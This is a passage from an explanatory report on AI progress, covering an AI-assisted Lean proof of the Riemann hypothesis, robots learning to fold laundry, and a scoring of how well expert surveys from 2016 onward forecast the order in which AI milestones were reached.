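Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians define by extending the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line, where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how much the number of primes below x can differ from a simple formula.

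OpenAI's October release had already included a proof that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly √x. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. Ignoring smaller factors, the error could be around 100 trillion under the October result and around 100 million under the Riemann hypothesis.

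Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. In the accompanying note, he says he combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and steered the work to the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Much of the later argument is in a field he says he has little mastery of. His timeline begins on 6 October with an idea from OpenAI's release that day, so the work took about six weeks. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had a draft of more than 900 pages, but he said it was far from ready.

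Few people had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Just before the announcement, forecasts on Metaculus still pointed to about 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

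The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. The day after its release, volunteers certified it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- **The statement.** Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described writing it there, so Alpöge did not get to choose the wording.
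- **The build.** Dozens of people ran the code without errors.
- **The match.** Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **The logic.** Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

One of those checkers went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), while the referees of the Kepler proof had needed four years.

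Two of the checkers have been proved never to accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Gödel's work explains why the proof needs that condition. Mathematicians who rely on these checkers are in the position Penrose's critics described, because they trust a foundation that they cannot prove consistent without assuming something stronger.

Checking the proof was much quicker than understanding it. Alpöge generated a prose version of more than 250,000 pages and decided it was unfit to publish. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check and provides a 265-page guide for human readers, which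 still assumes thirteen steps of the argument without proof.

### Which problems fell, and whether it took insight

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The ranking measures attention, which is only loosely related to importance. The research group METR (2026) considers a speed-up in mathematics likely but hard to measure, since counting solved problems says little about how much each is worth.

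The evidence suggests that AI does not mostly find counterexamples, even though a single one can settle a question and a machine can try a great many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release has almost the same share, and its results span most areas of mathematics.

Mathematicians who know the subject don't describe the solutions as brute force. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of them "deeply creative". Both used one of Sauer's own tricks, replacing a geometric shape with an object from another field. He thought the two problems could hardly be further apart. Sauer also mentions the common saying that mathematicians each have only a few tricks and apply them again and again, which suggests that borrowing a known trick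 is ordinary mathematical practice.

This is fairly direct evidence against Penrose. He meant an insight that, by definition, no computer has, so a theorem that a computer proves cannot have required it. His defenders can answer that Alpöge supplied the insight for the Riemann hypothesis, and he clearly supplied some. That answer is harder to apply to hundreds of October results that took about three hours of computing each. Penrose's claim could still be true in principle. Rubinstein's checks show that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so Gödel's argument never implied that a computer couldn't prove it.

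### Choosing and explaining

People still chose nearly all the questions. OpenAI gave its model a list of problems that mathematicians had already posed, and Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. Bloom had to work out what some of Erdős's vaguer questions should mean before anyone could solve them. Lean FRO says that in Tau Ceti, a project that uses AI to build a library of Lean proofs, people write the roadmaps, AI systems write and review the code, and the kernel checks it. This doesn't prove that AI would choose questions badly. But the value of a good question may not be clear for decades, and no kernel can check whether a question is good, so developers have much less to train on.

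Explanation has also lagged. Several people told Planned Obsolescence in August 2026 that AI agents could not yet explain their research well enough to write a publishable paper alone. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". By that standard, most of the year's output is unfinished. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expected new uses, some of them practical, to follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 results.

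### Task record

AI was winning mathematics contests by 2025 and proving major theorems by 2026. This report uses the second date in its ordering because it better fits Penrose's claim, which was about mathematical insight and not school competitions.

Proof-checking programs existed in 1989, but their libraries covered so little mathematics that nobody could state most research problems in them. The simulability rating is therefore 1 for 1989, rising to 2 by 2024. Data availability reaches 1 for contests, which have hundreds of thousands of published solutions, and 2 for research, counting the proofs in online papers. Counting only Lean proofs would lower the research rating to 1.

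| | Wins contests | Proves major theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | none | Penrose, 1989: mathematical insight is not computable |
| First demonstration | 2024 (Olympiad silver) | 1996 (Robbins conjecture, a smaller problem) |
| Skilled-human level | 2025 | 2026 |
| Ordinary service | does not apply | 2026 |
| Data availability | 0, then 1 | 0, then 2 |
| Simulability | 1, then 2 | 1, then 2 |
| Evaluation clarity | 1, then 2 | 0, then 2 |
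| Embodiment | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

The later ratings for research are the best possible on all four features, and better than those for chess in 1996. Even so, proof came 29 years after chess.

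## Folding laundry and other work with the hands

AI can now prove major theorems, but no robot yet folds a basket of mixed laundry as well and as fast as someone who does it for a living. Robots have come close on quality. Sunday's Memo folds ordinary clothes in unfamiliar homes and almost never needs help, but it takes about two minutes to fold a garment that most people could fold in well under one. This is the only one of the nine cases in which machines have not reached the level of a skilled human.

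### What people claimed about bodies and hands

Dreyfus devoted a chapter of his 1972 book to the body. He wrote that "an involved, situated, material body" is what sets people apart from machines. He argued that people make sense of the world partly through physical skills they cannot state as rules. Someone learning to drive or dance follows rules at first, slowly and awkwardly, and later stops needing them. A computer has no body to hold such skills, so a programmer would have to spell everything out, which Dreyfus thought would be an endless task.

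Dreyfus's argument was about thinking rather than chores. It implied that a program without a body would fall short in conversation or translation, and programs without bodies now do both. He never said that a robot could not fold a shirt, and he allowed that someone might build an artificial agent with a body, given parts enough like ours. He was right that bodily skill is hard to put into words, but wrong that conversation and translation depend on it.

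Claims about manual work itself have been weaker. In their 2003 paper, Autor, Levy and Murnane wrote that computers then had limited opportunities to replace people in cleaning buildings and driving trucks. Frey and Osborne forecast in 2013 that robots' problems with perceiving and handling things were unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two. That forecast has held so far, with seven years left to run. Moravec's paradox only ranks tasks by how hard they are for computers and doesn't rule any of them out.

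The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had been cautious in his predictions about self-driving cars, argued in September 2025 that current humanoid robots would not learn to be dexterous. Companies were training them mainly on video of people's hands, without touch data, although a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. His claim is about a method, like Fotland's remark that brute-force search was useless for Go.

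### Folding, from 25 minutes to two

Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that cloth is hard for robots to handle because a towel has no fixed shape to memorize and no single correct place to grip it, and a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch up or fall. In 2010, researchers at Berkeley had a two-armed robot fold 50 towels it had not seen before. It succeeded every time, taking about 25 minutes per towel.

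Companies then tried to sell folding machines. According to 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), the Japanese Laundroid cost $16,000 and its maker filed for bankruptcy in 2019, while FoldiMate appeared several times at the CES trade show and never reached a customer. Newer companies chose laundry because dropping a shirt does no harm and the robot can stay in one place while people bring it the clothes.

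Robots have got furthest with towels in commercial laundries, where every item is alike. DeGeurin describes a robot from the French company Gobano that worked an 18-hour shift with a 99.5% success rate. It got through 68% as many towels as a human worker, so its shift equalled about twelve hours of a person's work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check. It also cites a 24-hour run of 850 napkins at 60% of human speed. That is one napkin every 100 seconds, so either the fold was elaborate or the human in the comparison was very slow.

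Clothes in a home vary far more. In July 2026, Sunday tested its ACT-2 model on nine kinds of garment, not including socks or sheets, in homes that had supplied no training data. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026) reports 778 good folds in 785 attempts, some starting from inside-out trousers or clothes knocked to the floor. Leggings and blouses had the lowest success rates, though with only 19 blouses, a single failure lowers the rate by about five percentage points. People rated the folds 4.72 out of 5 on average.

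Figure's September test, in 30 rented homes, had a lower success rate but stricter scoring. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a towel had to end up fully folded and in the basket, and in the tidying task the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. The robot got no partial credit, and one safety intervention by a person counted as failure. It had practised the three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to it.

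| Robot | Work | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gobano | White towels, industrial laundry | 99.5% | 68% of a worker's output |
| Sunday's Memo | Nine kinds of garment, unfamiliar homes | 99.1% of folds | 2 min 13 s per fold (median) |
| Figure 03 | Towels, unfamiliar homes | 62% of whole tasks | over 5 min for four towels |
| Figure 03 | Making beds, unfamiliar homes | 67% of whole tasks | not given |
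| Figure 03 | Tidying toys, unfamiliar homes | 40% of whole tasks | about 1½ min in one video |

The breakdown by chore comes from Hart's *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (2026), and the timings come from 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Hart takes the low score for toys as a sign that robots fail when they have to handle objects in a cluttered room. The marking explains at least part of the low score, since a robot that dealt correctly with each toy 94% of the time would clear all 14 only about 42% of the time.

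Memo's success rate also falls when calculated per load. In the autumn trial in 20 homes, it folded about 15 garments a session. If each fold succeeds 99.1% of the time, about 87% of loads that size come out without a mistake, which is still much better than Figure's robot did with towels.

According to 周, Memo started folding within 20 minutes of arriving for that trial, and sorted more than 20 types of garment into four piles to suit the household. At July's speed, the trial's 1,860 garments would take about 69 hours, so the 0.2% of the time when people controlled Memo remotely comes to roughly eight minutes. That figure shows how seldom people had to take control, but not how many garments Memo folded badly.

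### Paid cleaning with a person at the controls

Selected applicants in San Francisco can already pay Tau Robotics $30 an hour for humanoid robots to clean their homes (ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026)). The company usually sends two robots, and a person in a central location operates each one with some help from AI (Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026)). In Beijing, a wheeled tidying robot accompanies a human cleaner on home visits (The Star's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026)).

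People can also order their own robot. Weave's Isaac 1 costs $7,999, or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). In August, 凤凰网科技 said that reliability in real homes was still unproven and that some robots needed several minutes per garment. Memo's trial has since resolved part of that doubt for one robot, but no household yet relies on a robot for laundry the way millions rely on machine translation.

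### Assembly

Factories have used robot arms for decades, but most repeat one programmed movement, such as welding the same joint on a car frame. Assembling varied parts without programmed steps is much harder. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain placed assembling IKEA furniture at the bottom of their five-step scale, "early research stage". The best robot they found could hold one type of plank in position while a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had special handles to make it easier to grip. In 2018, two robot arms in Singapore assembled the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but engineers had programmed the order of the steps.

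Plugging in cables rates one step higher. One system inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. That is impressive because a loose cable sags and twists much as cloth does, but the job is always the same. Nobody had shown a robot wiring the inside of a PC, a cramped space it could barely see into.

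Robots do reliable paid work where a company can arrange their surroundings. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, in an area that people stay out of. Homes are hard to arrange this way because their owners keep moving things.

### Running

Robots have improved much faster at running than at folding laundry. Twenty-one humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes, fell once, needed three battery changes and followed a human runner. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, steering itself. The human record is a little over 57 minutes.

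That is a threefold improvement in a year, on a closed road. Running also needs a body, balance and split-second reactions, so needing a body can't by itself explain why laundry has lagged. The difference is where robots can practise each task.

### How a robot learns to run in a simulator

Engineers give a program the weight of each of the robot's parts, the range of each joint and the strength of each motor, and the program calculates how the robot would move. A neural network controls the simulated joints. The program rewards it for moving at the requested speed and penalizes it for falling and wasting energy. One graphics processor can run thousands of simulated robots at once. In 2021 a team at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot this way to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on rough ground in about twenty, and then ran the same network on the real machine.

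A robot trained in a simulator can fail in the real world if the simulator is slightly wrong. Suppose the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8, so a foot can push sideways with up to 80% of the force pressing it down before it slides. The robot may learn a fast stride that pushes at 70%. It will then slip and fall on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.5.

The usual remedy, domain randomization, is to vary the simulated physics. Engineers might give each simulated robot a floor with a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.1, vary its weight, motor strength and sensor delay, and push it at random. The 70% stride now slips on about 43% of the floors, so training favors gentler strides, or a network that notices a slip and shortens its step. The real floor then falls within the range the network has trained on. The drawback is that the robot is somewhat more cautious than necessary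 on good ground.

Varying a simulator's numbers helps only if its equations are right and just the values are wrong. The equations are nearly right for walking, because a legged robot is a few dozen rigid parts that touch the ground in a few places. Cloth is harder to simulate because it bends everywhere at once, stretches differently along and across the weave, and rubs against itself in layers. What a fingertip feels when it pinches an edge depends on details of the contact that simulators only approximate. Rivière and Denain also point out that a robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

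Robot hands can still learn some skills in simulation. In 2019 OpenAI used domain randomization to teach a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, with about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand completed the hardest scrambles 20% of the time. Transfer to the real world is only part of the problem with cloth, since leading models in RoboUniverse-10K did much worse on cloth than on handovers even inside the simulator.

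### The 100,000-year gap

Without a good simulator, robots have to learn from recordings, which are scarce. In 2025 the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text that trains large language models, and that robots had nothing close to that much data. At 240 words a minute without a break, a person would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time.

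The main way to record a robot's movements has been teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Each hour of recording requires a robot and at least an hour of someone's time. Physical Intelligence, an American company, trained its 2024 model on about 10,000 hours. Others now record people's hands. Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours in late 2025, and Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) reports that Figure's collection of human activity, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second.

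| | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, 2024 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Generalist AI, 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Figure's Index, one year at the September 2026 rate | 18 million | 2,100 |
| Goldberg's estimate | 877 million | 100,000 |

At that rate Figure would need nearly 50 years to match Goldberg's estimate. But the estimate assumes that an hour of reading is worth an hour of robot practice, though nobody knows the true ratio, and that robots need as much data as language models do. Laundry needed much less. Sunday sent gloves that record hand movements and cost about $200 a pair to more than 2,000 paid people in some 500 homes. Even if all of them had worked full time for a year, they would have recorded about 450 years of data, less than half a percent of the gap.

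Goldberg advised getting robots to do useful work with conventional engineering and letting them collect data on the job, much as Waymo's cars do. Sunday's trial is a small start on that, since it also gathered sensor recordings for later training.

### Is it the body or the data?

Figure tested this by training two versions of the same model for the same robot, with the same data on the three chores, and giving only one of them earlier training on Index. In the unfamiliar homes, the version without Index succeeded 9% of the time, and the version with it succeeded 56% of the time (237 of 420 trials; 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026)). The hands and the cloth were the same for both versions, so the difference came from the training data. None of the test chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the improvement came mostly from recordings of people doing other things.

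Tau's cleaning service points the same way, though nobody designed it as a test. When a person controls the robot, its arms and grippers can vacuum a room or wipe out a fridge well enough for customers to pay. The robot's body is therefore adequate for at least some housework, but it lacks a good enough program to control it.

Brooks's point about touch still holds for finer work. Physical Intelligence's robot can open a lock with a key, but it takes about five times as long as a person, and it averaged about 52% success across a set of similarly fiddly tasks. More video may not help much with tasks that people do by feel. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. They think this matters little at home, where a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out, but it matters a great deal for matching a skilled human.

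The two explanations also overlap, since the data are missing mainly because the tasks need a body. People write to communicate, and the internet collects the text as a by-product. People had little reason to record their finger movements while folding a towel until companies began to pay for it. A high embodiment rating therefore predicts that AI will do a task later, but mostly because such tasks tend to have few recordings and poor simulators. Running and driving came sooner, and running had a simulator for legs, while driving had cars that record traffic as they go.

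### Task record

Folding laundry does not yet count as done, so it ranks last. A judge who ignored speed could date it to 2026 based on Memo's folds, which would tie it with mathematical proof.

The first ratings are for 2013, and they would be the same for 2003. There was no simulator in which a robot could usefully practise with clothes, and there were hardly any recordings. Evaluation clarity is 1 throughout, because people mostly agree on whether a shirt is well folded. The data rating for 2026 is the least certain. Public collections justify a 1, but if just 1% of a year's recordings for Index show people folding things, they would provide about 11 million one-minute examples, which would justify a 2.

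| | Folding laundry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Frey and Osborne, 2013: robots' problems with handling things unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two |
| First demonstration | 2010 (towels) |
| Skilled-human level | not reached by December 2026 |
| Ordinary service | not yet for mixed clothes; towels in commercial laundries by early 2026 |
| Data availability | 0, then 1 |
| Simulability | 0, then 1 |
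| Evaluation clarity | 1, then 1 |
| Embodiment | 2, then 2 |

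## How well experts forecast the order

Laundry is the only one of the nine cases that machines have not yet mastered, though AI researchers expected it to come early. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecasts ranked it eighth of 32 milestones and the Putnam mathematics contest 31st. Most of the forecasts were for ten years or less, so those dates have now arrived.

A forecast can get the order right even if it dates every task ten years too late, and it can get the order badly wrong even if its dates are right on average. The four features can predict only the order, so they have to predict it better than the experts do.

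### What the researchers answered in 2016

Each researcher made forecasts for four milestones chosen at random. The Putnam question got answers from 45 people, laundry from 30 and a bestselling novel from 27. About half the researchers gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The rest gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Some medians therefore come from only about fifteen people.

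These are some of the medians that AI Impacts published. The last column comes from the researchers who gave probabilities.

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 year | 3 | 5.5 | 70% |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 90% |
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 55% |
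| Write simple Python programs | 3 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27.5% |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20% |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 10 | 30 | 50 | 1% |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 15 | 35 | 55 | 5% |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 10 | 50 | 90 | 5% |

The wording of the question changed the forecasts a great deal. Researchers who were asked for years gave AI an even chance of writing a Top 40 song within ten years, while those who were asked for probabilities put the chance at 27.5%. The first group gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being feasible by 2026, compared with 16 for the second group. Grace and colleagues combined the two sets of answers and got 20. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts.

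The forecast also depends on how the answers are averaged. Among researchers who gave years, the median forecast was a 50% chance of an AI bestseller by 2046. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and got 2049. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues averaged the same answers differently and got 2059.

The forecast order varied much less than the forecast dates. Under either wording, laundry came seventh or eighth, and the bestseller, the Putnam and top theorems came last.

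### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Levermore (2023) took the median forecasts of the researchers who had given years and checked which milestones someone had publicly reached by February 2023. The survey counted a milestone as "feasible" if a lab could reach it within a year, so he compared results 6.5 years after the survey with forecasts for 5.5 years after it. He counted ten milestones as reached and estimated that the experts had expected about nine.

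He then calculated a Brier score, which measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. It is the average squared difference between each milestone's forecast probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time.

Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. The table follows his method and his verdicts.

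| Forecast chance | Milestones | Reached | Penalty if reached | Penalty if not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | | | 6.80 |

The experts' forecasts scored 0.21 (6.80 divided by 32). Levermore also tested errors of date and errors of order separately. Making every forecast 1.5 times later worsened the score to 0.27, and making them all 1.5 times earlier worsened it to 0.29, so the experts' dates were not badly off overall. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones, to test the order, worsened the score to 0.31. He concluded that the experts had some idea of which areas would move fastest.

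The experts did beat the shuffled forecasts, but the shuffled score of 0.31 overstates their lead because Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once. The average over all shuffles is about 0.27. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, and so expected nine of the 32 to be met, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. Rounding may have hurt the experts' score, since a milestone with even odds of being met within ten years counted as having only a 10% chance within 5.5 years.

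A simpler comparison gives the same impression. AI had reached four of the eight milestones that the experts had given at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. If the forecasts had contained no information, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 19% of the time.

Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Of the six milestones that AI reached despite a 10% forecast, five involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of open question, and explaining a machine's moves in a game. The sixth was generating video of a scene from a new angle. The four it failed to reach despite a 50% forecast were StarCraft, Angry Birds, a test of learning Atari games quickly, and laundry.

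### Disputed verdicts

Some of these verdicts were close calls. According to Rethink Priorities, Levermore changed two of them within days, deciding that AI had not mastered StarCraft but could explain its play. The changes raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft change had no effect, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The whole increase came from the other change, to a milestone with a 10% forecast.

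Three months after ChatGPT came out, Levermore also judged that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. He did not count the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as reached, while Zhang and colleagues considered it met in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark. If both milestones count as reached, the score rises to 0.26, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time.

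The Python verdict could be reversed. The question allows the system only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, but language models have trained on vast amounts of public code, including sorting programs. That breaks the condition if it applies to training and not just to the request.

Zhang and colleagues were much stricter than Levermore. They counted only two milestones, poker and Atari, as achieved by January 2022, when the 2016 researchers would have expected about four. ChatGPT and other systems released in 2022 explain only part of the difference from Levermore's count of ten.

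### The milestones in December 2026

The ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. The evidence shows reasonably well whether 16 of the 32 milestones were reached. The judgments that a milestone was reached are Levermore's, except those for translation, poker, Atari, the race and the Putnam.

| Milestone | Even odds after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years | reached, 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) |
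| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | reached by 2023 |
| Sort very long lists of numbers | 5 | reached by 2023 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 5 | reached by 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 5.5 | not reached: still too slow |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 7 | reached by 2025 |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 | reached by 2023 |
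| Generate video of a scene from a new angle | 10 | reached by 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise like a typical person | 10 | reached by 2023, though open to dispute |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | reached by 2023 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 10 | reached by 2023 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 10 | reached by 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | reached, 2020 (Zhang and colleagues) |
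| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 10 | reached, 2026 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 10 | not reached: "Rubberz" peaked at no. 58 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | reached, 2025 |

The result for the five-kilometer race is inferred from a half-marathon. The robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged a pace that would cover five kilometers in about 12 minutes, faster than anyone has run that distance. The forecast was off by a month or two.

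The other 16 milestones are doubtful, which means only that the evidence does not settle the exact wording:

- **Games:** Angry Birds, StarCraft from a video of the screen, Go with no more practice games than a person has played, half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes.
- **Language and voice:** the school essay, telephone banking, reading aloud like a voice actor, translating speech learned from subtitled films, and translating a newly discovered language.
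- **Everything else:** recognising an object from one earlier photograph, working out the laws of a virtual world, imitating a particular singer perfectly, assembling any LEGO set, the bestseller, and top theorems.

A model that proves open theorems can almost certainly write a good school essay, though the essay would also have to get past plagiarism detectors. Assembling LEGO looks much less likely, since Rivière and Denain still placed furniture assembly at the early research stage in February 2026. For unfamiliar games, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave AI only about an 80% chance of playing a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, without special training.

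Of the 28 milestones with even odds by 2026, AI has reached 13 and missed two, and the other 13 are doubtful. Forecasts from researchers who gave years imply that AI would have reached about 18 of all 32 milestones by now, and forecasts from those who gave probabilities imply about 13. The count so far is 14, including the Putnam. If AI has also reached half of the doubtful milestones, the total is 22, and both groups were too cautious. By either measure, the experts forecast the overall pace fairly well, considering how little anyone knew about language models in 2016.

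### Counting the pairs

The order is harder to score because many milestones have no exact date. AI had reached eleven of the settled milestones by February 2023, reached three more in 2025 or 2026, and has not reached the other two. Comparing milestones across these three groups gives 61 pairs in which one clearly came first. The 2016 median forecasts put 28 of these pairs in the right order and 18 in the wrong order, and tied the other 15.

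Many pairs are tied because 15 of the 32 milestones had a median forecast of exactly ten years. Researchers seem to have used "ten years" as a round number for tasks that looked possible but not imminent, so they hardly ranked those tasks.

Ten of the 18 wrong pairs involve laundry. Without laundry, the experts ordered 24 pairs correctly and eight incorrectly, which is respectable. They correctly put the Putnam after answering questions and writing simple programs.

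Leaving out the doubtful games probably makes the experts look better than they were, though. If AI has not reached any of those five, the count becomes 43 right and 61 wrong, with 27 ties, which is worse than chance. The experts have a good defense, because the question was about what a top lab could do if it tried, and few labs now have much reason to master Angry Birds. That defense does not apply to laundry, which several well-funded companies have been trying to automate.

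The researchers thought data mattered. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent thought AI would have made 40% less progress over the previous decade if half as much effort had gone into training datasets. But they expected robots to fold laundry years before AI could write simple Python programs, even though hardly any recordings of laundry folding existed and the internet already had plenty of Python examples.

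### The four tasks expected last

AI reached the Putnam milestone about nine and a half years after the survey, though the forecast had been 35 years. The researchers who gave probabilities had put the chance of this happening within ten years at 5%.

The 2016 question on top theorems was about a system that "routinely and autonomously" proves publishable theorems and also comes up with them. By autumn 2026, AI was proving publishable results by the hundred, about 40 years ahead of the median forecast, but people had posed nearly all the problems. On a strict reading, AI has therefore done only half of the task, though it is the harder half if published papers are a fair guide to what mathematicians find difficult.

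One self-published novel with substantial AI text sold about 80,000 copies, which suggests that such a book could make the *New York Times* bestseller list. But those sales took several months, and the total doesn't show whether the novel sold enough in any single week to qualify.

**A newly discovered language.** The system would have to translate the language as well as a team of human experts, using one document written in both that language and English, much as scholars had the Rosetta Stone. The nearest evidence is that machine translation into Maasai was still largely unusable in 2025, even with a whole Bible to learn from. That is not quite the same test, because translating into a language is harder than translating out of it.

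The experts were right that mathematics contests would come after simple programming and question answering, but their dates were decades too late. They got the order wrong when they predicted that AI would fold laundry and write a pop song before it won the Putnam. They may have judged each task partly by how few people can do it, and far fewer people can win the Putnam than can learn to fold a shirt.

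### The 2019 and 2023 surveys

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, with 296 researchers and 18 of the original milestones. They asked when a task would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check than feasibility and should produce later dates. Even so, 13 of the 18 dates moved earlier. The forecast for a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, the forecast for the Putnam moved 29 years earlier, and the one for top theorems moved 12 years earlier. The team thought new language models might explain the change for the novel.

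The forecast date for Angry Birds moved from 2020 to 2022. Five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57, the researchers also gave even odds that AI would reach the Atari milestone by 2024. Researchers asked in 2016 had given a date of 2033, averaged the same way, so most of the error was gone three years later.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 21 of the 32 original tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year earlier. Because a year had also passed, the average forecast wait shortened by about two years, a modest change for the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

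The 2023 survey also added some new tasks. These are the ones that the researchers expected to take more than ten years:

| Task | Expected wait from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | 12 years |
| Replicate a leading machine learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write such a paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 22 |
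| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

The last of these tasks, solving one problem from a list of famous unsolved problems without further human input, arrived in three years. OpenAI's model did something close to this with its list of about 4,000 problems. The researchers had expected a robot to wire a house first, but in 2026 nobody had shown a robot wiring even the inside of a PC. Researchers' forecasts for mathematics had moved much earlier since 2016, but they still expected some difficult manual work to come before it.

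### Forecasts of test scores

More recent panels mostly forecast how well AI will score on a particular test by a particular date. They give good evidence about dates and less about order.

In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, on four questions about AI the superforecasters had given the results that AI later achieved an average chance of 9.7%, and the subject experts had given them 24.6%. The largest error was again in mathematics. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture,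 so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

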